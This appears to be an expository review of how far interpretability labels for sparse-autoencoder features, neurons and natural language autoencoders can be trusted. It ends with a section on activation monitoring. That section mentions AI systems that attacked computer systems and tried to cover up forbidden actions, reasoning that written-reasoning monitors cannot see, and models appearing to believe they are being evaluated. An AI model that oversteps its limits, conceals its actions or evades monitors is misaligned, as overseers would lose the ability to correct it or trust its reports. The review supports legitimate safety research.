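
| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
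| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian text 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as on reworded English, which is the largest gap in the study. In layer 16 that ratio was only 1.4, and in layer 53 the failure rate on Serbian was only twice that on Russian. Karne treats the gaps as upper bounds because the features were selected for being active on the English and Russian versions, which makes failures in those languages less likely.

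The comparison between alphabets doesn't have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used in the selection. In layer 53, the features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). For example, a feature labelled "political leaders" was inactive only on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about the Chinese president Hu.

These figures hardly depend on how the labels are worded. Karne used the wording only to exclude features whose labels described surface form, and the miss rates were about the same with those features included. So the study shows that features respond unevenly to the same meaning, and any label that names only the meaning will leave out that unevenness. Karne looked only at the last token, so some of the "silent" features may have been active earlier in the sentence.

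A badly measured label can't explain the difference between the alphabets, because the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence mean exactly the same thing. The model may recognise the topic less reliably in Cyrillic, so that the feature holds a wrong value of the labelled quantity. Or the feature may follow something narrower than the topic, such as the topic in familiar kinds of text. Karne reports that 40 to 45% of web pages are in English and less than 0.3% are in Serbian, with Latin the more common alphabet, which would fit either explanation. Asking the model questions about the sentences its features missed would help decide between them.

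### Exceptions taken over by another feature

A feature can also be inactive on some inputs because a different feature activates in its place. Researchers call this *feature absorption*, and it results from the way sparse autoencoders learn.

Let $s$ be a direction for "starts with S" and $w$ a direction for the word "snake", both of length 1 and at right angles. On "snake", the model's activations contain $s+w$. Suppose the training penalty is the sum of the feature coefficients. Two features, one along $s$ and one along $w$, can reconstruct $s+w$ with coefficients of 1 each, for a penalty of 2. A single feature along $(s+w)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs it equally well with a coefficient of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "snake".

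*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the hypothetical case of a feature that is active on 95% of tokens beginning with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. Someone reading the feature's strongest examples would not suspect the exceptions. Detection scoring would probably miss them too, because it tests a label on passages where the feature is active and on random passages. An exception such as "Snake" could appear only among the random passages, and only by chance.

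First letters make a good test case because a computer can check them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) compared features that seemed to track a letter with linear probes trained to recognise it, and no autoencoder did as well as the probes. When an autoencoder used few features at a time, its letter features were usually right when active but missed many words. Using more features at a time reduced the misses but made the letter features active on the wrong words more often. Tuning the autoencoders' settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

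A missed word isn't enough to show absorption, since the activations might not encode the letter. *SAEBench* therefore first identifies the main feature for a letter, or several if the letter is split among them. It then looks for words where these features don't fully account for the activation along the probe's direction and other features contribute the rest.

In such a case the model still has the correct information about the letter, but in another feature with a different label. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that we can't infer from an inactive feature that the model lacks the information. The same caution applies to the Serbian sentences, since a more general feature may have been active instead, as Karne notes.

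### One label for many features

A correct label for one feature may describe many others equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features from two small language models that researchers had labelled by hand. There were only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other, including 101 labelled "plural nouns".

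McCann also calculated how much a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722\approx9.5$ bits, and the labels provided 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to a choice among $2^{2.85}\approx7$ features.

Shared labels are probably less of a problem than this collection suggests. Nearly all the most common labels concern singular and plural, or "he" and "she", so the researchers seem to have picked many features from one small area of grammar. Some repetition is also harmless, because two models, or two layers of one model, can each have a feature for plural nouns. But the researchers' notes show real differences between features with the same label. One "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra, another in scientific writing and code, and some predicted verb forms such as "are" and "were". The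 label "head-direction cell" also hides differences, since it covers both the classical cells and the theta-rhythmic ones.

Detection scoring can't reveal whether a label also fits neighbouring features, because it tests the label against only one feature. McCann proposes asking the judge to use the label to tell the feature apart from its neighbours, the eight features most often active on the same texts. For each neighbour, the test would compare texts that activate the feature but not the neighbour with texts that do the reverse. A label that fits both would score about 0.5. McCann didn't run this test, which would need roughly 32 times as much judging as detection scoring.

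### What three experts found

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive tool for finding out why labels fail, and applied it to 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 activating passages and three labels by different language models, each label with three scores. Three interpretability researchers each used the tool for about two hours and sorted some of the features into five categories by hand.

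| Category | Meaning | Features sorted by hand, per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels describe what the passages share | 41, 40, 61 |
| Noisy activation | The passages have nothing coherent in common | 16, 20, 25 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | 26, 16, 14 |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a shared form, such as part of a word | 3, 6, 4 |
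| Missed context | The labels leave out a shared topic or tone | 2, 3, 2 |

Each expert blamed the feature much more often than the label. A better label can't help when the passages that activate a feature have nothing in common. Incoherent splitting is also impossible to see by looking at one feature at a time. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but seemed to leave out only "state", which had its own feature. The two labels looked fine until an expert read them side by side.

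These counts don't measure how common each failure is, because the tool that selected features for the experts favoured ambiguous ones. A classifier extended each expert's judgments to all 16,384 features and put 45 to 51% of them in the "well explained" category. But its decisions agreed poorly with reference answers that one of the researchers prepared with a language model's help, scoring 0.23 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65.

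When Kim and colleagues sorted the features by score instead of by human judgment, they put 58% of the noisy features in the reference set under "well explained" and only 10% in the right category. The experts' results, including the part the classifier filled in, correctly identified 67 to 87% of the noisy features. The scores might have done better with a stricter threshold, since the one used was 0.35 and guessing gives 0.5. However, the experts recognised only 55 to 75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the scores.

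Labels can also mislead the people who check them. One expert read the labels' common theme before reading the passages, looked for "missing" things, found few, and rejected the labels. On a second look, the expert saw that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and accepted them. The two experts who read the passages first didn't have to reverse any decisions of this kind.

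### Good labels for partly random features

Researchers often treat a high label score as evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by preventing autoencoders from learning properly, much as neuroscientists shift a spike train in time to see how much apparent information remains. In the version most like a normal autoencoder, each feature started with a random direction and could turn at most 37 degrees from it (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The labels of these partly random features scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and included plausible concepts such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

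"Partly random" still leaves a lot of room to learn. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, the feature can move to

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

whose cosine similarity with $u$ is 0.6. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So a feature could get much closer to a useful direction than chance would bring it.

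The autoencoder could also learn when each feature should be active, which is what a label describes. In another version, Korznikov and colleagues fixed the random weights that determine when a feature responds and let the autoencoder learn only the threshold and the output direction. Only about 30% of the features in that version scored above 0.7. So label scores do fall when the pattern of activity is close to random.

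The labels of trained features can still be true despite the 0.87, because a label can correctly describe when even a partly random feature is active. But the score doesn't show whether the model uses the feature as a unit in its computation, and much of what makes features easy to describe may come from the text. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a similar result, in which autoencoders trained on language models with random, untrained weights got label scores close to those for trained models in several settings.

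Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They mixed 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and set each autoencoder to the correct number of features and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its features aren't the true ones, which fits Grindrod's example of the strips of printed words.

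### Do neurons have "one main job"?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because a model's own neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata had earlier started an OpenAI project that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function (counting positive and negative activations separately), another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

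Saying that a neuron has "one main job" is a judgment that the things it responds to belong together, and it allows for small offshoots. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

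This claim is about whether a good label could exist, so it can be true of a neuron whose actual label is poor. For example, the label "iy" would not predict the neuron's activity on "do it yourself", even though the neuron's history connects the two. A longer label might cover both, but we would have to know the connection to write it.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues give a more exact definition and test labels directly. They traced which parts of the newer model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drive each neuron and which parts use its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage.

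The comparison was again with random text, so the figure is open to the same objection as any detection score. Two other results are harder to explain away. The researchers could use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description also undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

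Tigges and colleagues also respond to the complaint that labels fit only the strongest examples. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass through the model's expert layers, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter so little, a label that ignores them misses little of what the neuron does. This defence works for someone who wants to understand the neuron's main effect, but not for someone who uses the label to infer what a text contains from a weak activation.

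inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the sparsity result on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 to 286,000 in the largest. A reader of labels would therefore have more of them to check in a larger model. The post doesn't test the 90% claim, though it announces a study that will. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found neurons to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which likewise leaves the accuracy of labels open.

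Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, measured what a neuron adds to the model's output. They found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is not direct evidence of what makes the neuron active. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" to the output for both. The neuron's automatic label, which describes when it is active, doesn't mention John.

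The John neuron had one clear function, but its label was uninformative because it described the wrong side of the neuron. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an AI agent or a similarity search chose neurons using information about both sides: the passages that activated them most strongly, their automatic labels and the words they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some of this performance is due to the passages and promoted words rather than the labels.

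## What test would show that a feature means what its label says?

A label is easier to test in an AI model than in a mouse, because researchers know the input exactly and can read and edit every activation. A mouse's neurons fire irregularly even when nothing relevant changes, so no label could predict all of their activity. In a model, the same text produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding, so any activity that a label doesn't predict must depend on some other property of the input.

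But the labels are less well defined, since most have no measured value. The features also depend on how researchers look for them, while a mouse has the same neurons whatever method they use. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, cite evidence that no basic set of features stays the same across sparse autoencoders of different sizes. Cammarata argues that researchers don't need a dictionary of features, because the network's own neurons are the parts they can interpret. So a label may fail because it is wrong or because the feature was a poor thing to label.

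A convincing test would have four parts. Researchers would compare the label with specific rival variables as well as with chance. If a rival variable is derived from the model's own activity, they would derive it without the unit they are predicting. They would include cases where the label and its rivals predict different activity. Finally, they would edit the feature and check that the model's behaviour changes in the way the label implies.

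### An invented example

In an invented example, a feature has the automatic label "French text". French usually contains accented letters, so the feature might respond to those instead. To test this, we collect 50 passages for each combination of language (French or not) and accented letters (present or absent), then count how many in each group activate the feature.

| Passages | Feature active on | "French" is right on | "Accented letters" is right on |
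|---|---|---|---|
| French, with accented letters | 48 of 50 | 48 | 48 |
| French, without them | 6 of 50 | 6 | 44 |
| Other languages, with accented letters | 45 of 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Other languages, without them | 1 of 50 | 49 | 49 |
| Total | | 108 of 200 (54%) | 186 of 200 (93%) |

On these passages, "French" predicts the feature's activity little better than a coin toss. On ordinary text, the two labels would have scored almost the same. A sample of 10,000 passages might include 490 in French with accented letters, 10 in French without them, 20 in other languages with them, and 9,480 in other languages without them. If the feature is active at the same rates as in the table, "French" correctly predicts its activity on 97.6% of the sample and "accented letters" on 97.9%. The scores are close because the labels make different predictions for only 30 passages. Anyone who compared "French"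 only with chance would have been satisfied with it.

The label "accented letters" isn't established either, because "letters outside the English alphabet" fits the same four groups equally well. We would need passages in Russian or Greek to tell the two labels apart. The feature was also active on six French passages without accents but on only one such passage in another language. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine, so 50 passages per group are too few to tell whether the feature also responds slightly to French.

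The table tests only the presence reading of the label, which is that the feature is active when the text is French. To test the use reading, we need to know what the feature does. If we switched it on in the middle of an English sentence and the model continued in French, "French text" would describe the feature's effect well, even though "accented letters" better describes what activates it.

### Matching a loop to a list of candidates

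CIRCOL is a method for systematically comparing a label with named alternatives. Persistent cohomology can find a loop in data but can't identify which variable the loop corresponds to. Grande and Meilă designed CIRCOL, published in July 2026 in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, to determine which circular variables on a researcher's list, if any, explain the loop.

Numbers on the edges between neighbouring data points describe the loop, as in the decoding of the mouse's angle. CIRCOL gives each candidate variable the same kind of numbers by taking the shortest turn between its values at the two ends of each edge. From these it calculates a coefficient, which for a smooth variable should be the number of full turns the variable makes during one trip around the loop. An unrelated variable gets about 0, and heading should get 1 on a ring of head-direction cells (or −1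 if the loop runs the other way).

Twice the heading also winds around the ring, so to select the simpler variable, CIRCOL scores each candidate by a weighted sum of its squared turns. On a ring of eight evenly spaced points with every weight set to 1, heading turns by an eighth of a circle at each step and scores $8\times(1/8)^2=0.125$. Twice the heading turns by a quarter and scores $8\times(1/4)^2=0.5$. CIRCOL then picks the lowest-scoring candidates that account for all the loops.

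Grande and Meilă tried this on simulations of ethanol, in which the molecule's changing shape traced two loops. Their candidates were torsion angles, which measure how far one part of the molecule is twisted relative to another. CIRCOL picked one angle for each loop. It rejected angles that wound around neither loop, and angles that wound around both but scored worse.

They also tested CIRCOL on recordings of head-direction cells from the mouse postsubiculum, where the tracked heading got a coefficient close to 1. They then removed the tracked heading from the list of candidates, chose seven cells whose preferred directions covered the circle, and made one candidate for each order of these cells around a ring. There are $7!/(7\times2)=360$ such orders if rotations and reversals count as the same, and CIRCOL picked the correct one.

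This is good evidence that CIRCOL can find the right kind of variable, but it can't resolve the puzzle in the mouse. The coefficient only counts turns, and two angles that always stay less than 180 degrees apart make the same number of turns around any loop. The tracked heading and an internal heading that sometimes drifts by 30 degrees would both get a coefficient of 1. The cost doesn't compare them fairly either, because it favors variables that change smoothly across the cloud of neural activity, as a decoded angle does by construction.

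CIRCOL also works only when a feature forms a clear loop, which many don't, and it can only select from the list it is given. However, it can show that nothing on the list explains the loop, which we wouldn't learn from scoring a label only against chance.

### Weekdays on a circle

Language models contain rings too. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week, and the months, as points around a circle. Labelling a single direction gives an incomplete picture of such a feature. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees apart, so a direction that points exactly at Monday also responds to Sunday and Tuesday, at $\cos 51.4^\circ\approx0.62$ of its full strength. It would look like a "Monday" feature with some unexplained activity on two other days.

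"Position in the week" is a better label for the whole circle, and it has clear alternatives, such as the alphabetical order of the days' names. The seven days have 360 possible circular orders, as do the seven cells in the CIRCOL experiment, so calendar order is unlikely to fit best by chance.

The label also predicts what should happen in arithmetic. To find the day two days after Monday, a model that uses the circle must move two sevenths of the way around it, or about 103 degrees. Moving the starting day around the circle should therefore move the answer by the same amount. Engels and colleagues edited the circle in such tasks, and according to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, the edits showed that the models compute with the whole plane of the circle rather than with any single direction in it.

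### Concepts that occur together

Real text rarely contains every combination of two concepts equally often, but researchers can generate a set of sentences that does. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a grammar that produces sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. The grammar assigns these labels, so nobody has to judge which ones apply.

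Mueller and colleagues varied how strongly pairs of properties were correlated, for instance by making most science sentences positive. They trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations from these sentences in two small language models, and measured how closely the best feature for each concept followed the true label. Most methods, including probes trained on the correct labels, began to do worse when the correlation exceeded 0.5. One type of autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, kept performing well until the correlation was perfect. Probes did best overall by a substantial margin, so a researcher who already knows which concept to look for should probably train a probe.

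In the French example, the label was wrong because somebody wrote it from unrepresentative passages, but here the correlation affected the feature itself. If nearly all the positive sentences in the training text are about science, an autoencoder may learn a feature that mixes the two, and rewording the label will not separate them.

Most of the features in the study responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. Probes improved noticeably as they were given more features, up to about ten. The held-out unit test would work well here. Researchers could combine nine of the features for "science" and check whether they predict the tenth better than the true domain does. Label error could explain such a result in the mouse, but these sentences have no label error. If the nine features did predict better, either the model would have misclassified the domain of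 some sentences, or the ten features would share something else, such as a response to formal vocabulary.

### Editing a feature

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether changing a feature for one concept affects only that concept. For each concept, they took the feature with the most influence on it and set it to five times its highest value in the training sentences. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed. The intended concept became more likely, as expected from the feature's label, but other concepts also became more likely.

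Selectivity here is the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on all unrelated ones. The average was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, autoencoder and correlation. At 0.3, the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense" and "passive voice", so each changed very roughly 40% as much as the intended one. A few features were far more selective.

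Correlations in the training sentences didn't cause the side effects, which were about as large when the correlation was 0.1 as when it was 0.9. The features didn't interfere with one another either, since editing two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Each feature responded to only one concept, but editing it had broad effects. However, the probes are a proxy for the model's behaviour, and Mueller and colleagues didn't evaluate the text it would have written.

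Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did read the text, and varied the edit's strength. Their *steering grid* has a column for each strength and a row for each kind of edit: one feature, several features together, or a random direction. Researchers usually check a label by editing one feature at one typical strength, which fills a single cell of the grid.

One feature of the language model Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", based on the passages that activated it most. The unedited model gave a disclaimer 87.5% of the time when asked about its identity. If the label described the feature's effect, adding more of the feature should have kept that rate high. The researchers first added 500 units, about a third of the typical length of an activation in that layer, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. With 1,000 units, the disclaimers disappeared. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting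 200 units of a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes a range of activity rather than what the direction does. The result is less general than this may suggest. Only a minority of Qwen's philosophical answers were fully coherent, though Gemma's answers passed every check. A planned search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch, because the text had already become incoherent at the strengths where its style changed. A feature may also never reach such strengths in normal use, in which case its label could still be adequate for normal text.

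This kind of test needs a good check for coherence. Researchers commonly detect broken text by looking for repeated loops and unusual lengths, but these detectors found no broken text in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A change in behaviour might therefore reflect only damage, which would be little evidence for or against the label.

Suppressing three features together had an effect that their labels, "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos", would not suggest. When the researchers suppressed any one feature by 500 units, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three, it filled the recipe with placeholder words.

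Together, the three directions shift the activations by about 955 units, so the combined edit was also nearly twice as strong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared it with random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the combined edit (9.7%) and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions (0.25%), so strength alone can't explain the damage. The three features seem to contribute to something that the model also needs for ordinary instructions, and each can make up for the loss of another.

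### Reading the effect from the weights

Researchers can also predict what a feature does before they edit it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, made such predictions using only the weights of the model and its autoencoder, without example passages. A feature adds its direction to the model's activations, and the model's final step turns activations into a score for each possible next token. Applying that final step to the direction alone shows which tokens the feature promotes. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

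A feature passed Liu and Deng's test if the ten tokens it promoted most were similar to one another in spelling and in meaning as the model represents it, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models passed. That share depends on the thresholds they chose, but a language model's independent judgments of the token lists closely matched the classification.

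Liu and Deng then switched off features that had passed the test, each on the passage that activated it most, and measured the change in the score of its top token. For comparison, they switched off a failed feature of the same size that was active at the same place. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was 0.8 to 7.1 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the failed feature.

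Part of this effect follows from arithmetic, because removing a direction aligned with a token lowers that token's score unless later layers compensate. The experiment shows that they don't fully compensate. But it measured only one token, so it doesn't show that "cold things" describes everything the feature does.

The weights also help identify features that no topic describes well, such as those that mainly influence which earlier tokens the model's attention heads retrieve information from. Liu and Deng used the weights to find these features, then switched them off. This typically changed attention at least nine times as much as switching off matched features, and often far more. An automatic label would describe the passages where such a feature is active, but not its main effect, which is on attention.

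In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly respond to particular input tokens, while many in late layers promote particular output tokens. A feature may therefore need one label for what activates it and another for what it does. For example, one neuron responds to John the Ripper and promotes "John".

### Descriptions in whole sentences

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an entire activation in a few lines of English instead of labelling features one by one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built these at Anthropic from two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for making the rebuilt activation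 close to the original.

That reward does not require the description to be true or even readable. The descriptions are in ordinary English because both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude, and because a penalty keeps the writer close to that style. The finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Their descriptions were often right about the theme of a passage and wrong about details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions.

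Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction is the wrong evidence for an explanation. They imagine a description whose first half lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second half explains the state as the model's decision to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, we could delete the second half without lowering the reconstruction score. We could also replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. The score therefore measures whether a description identifies the state, but not whether it correctly explains what the state does.

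They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Both "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" identify the Texas feature, but only the second explains why it is active here, and so why changing it should change the answer.

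The argument has experimental support. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports training an autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B after replacing Claude's summaries with deliberately false statements. This autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained one, even though a judge rated 99.3% of its claims about the text implausible. Only 7.6% of the normally trained autoencoder's claims were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% at the start.

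The last paragraph of each description seems to explain how this is possible. It usually quotes the final word of the passage correctly, even when everything else is invented. An autoencoder trained on that paragraph alone still explained 67% of the variance. The experiment used one small, older model and little training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes rated plausible, but it explained only 61% of the variance. So an autoencoder can do better on accuracy and worse on reconstruction, or the reverse.

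Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer evidence beyond reconstruction by editing a description. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

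Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out a state that affects the output, but deny that this vindicates the reconstruction score, because the evidence came from the edit. They seem right, but this also means that individual descriptions from a natural language autoencoder can pass a proper test. The edits fail half the time, which may be because the plan is spread over other words and layers or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

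The hardest descriptions to test are those that attribute a belief to the model, such as the belief that somebody is evaluating it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions were more common in evaluations than in real conversations, and became rarer as the evaluations were made more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. To distinguish this state from a belief about being evaluated, we would need cases such as an obviously artificial prompt from a real user and a realistic prompt in a disguised evaluation. If the model had reason to believe that the realistic prompt was a test, a description of its belief should mention a test, while a description driven by artificial style should not.

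Šekrst and Geld also worry about how people will read these descriptions. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), introduced the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". A regulator might then treat a description as a confession, or a missing description as proof of innocence.

### The case for using imperfect labels

Researchers who monitor current models can't wait until every label has passed all these tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. The team now focuses on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind and proposed working directly on safety problems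 and measuring progress by experiment.

Lindsey's case rests partly on the alternatives becoming less effective. The simplest way to monitor a model is to read its answers and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of these incidents need to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and its written reasoning may not show this.

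A label can help an investigation before anyone knows exactly what the feature represents. If a description of an activation mentions concealment, investigators can search the transcript, change the prompt or edit the activation to find out whether the model was concealing something. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. These descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers could find these faulty examples even if "the model believes the user is Russian" was not the right description.

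An automatic monitor has less opportunity to check, because it must act on many more activations than people can investigate. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.
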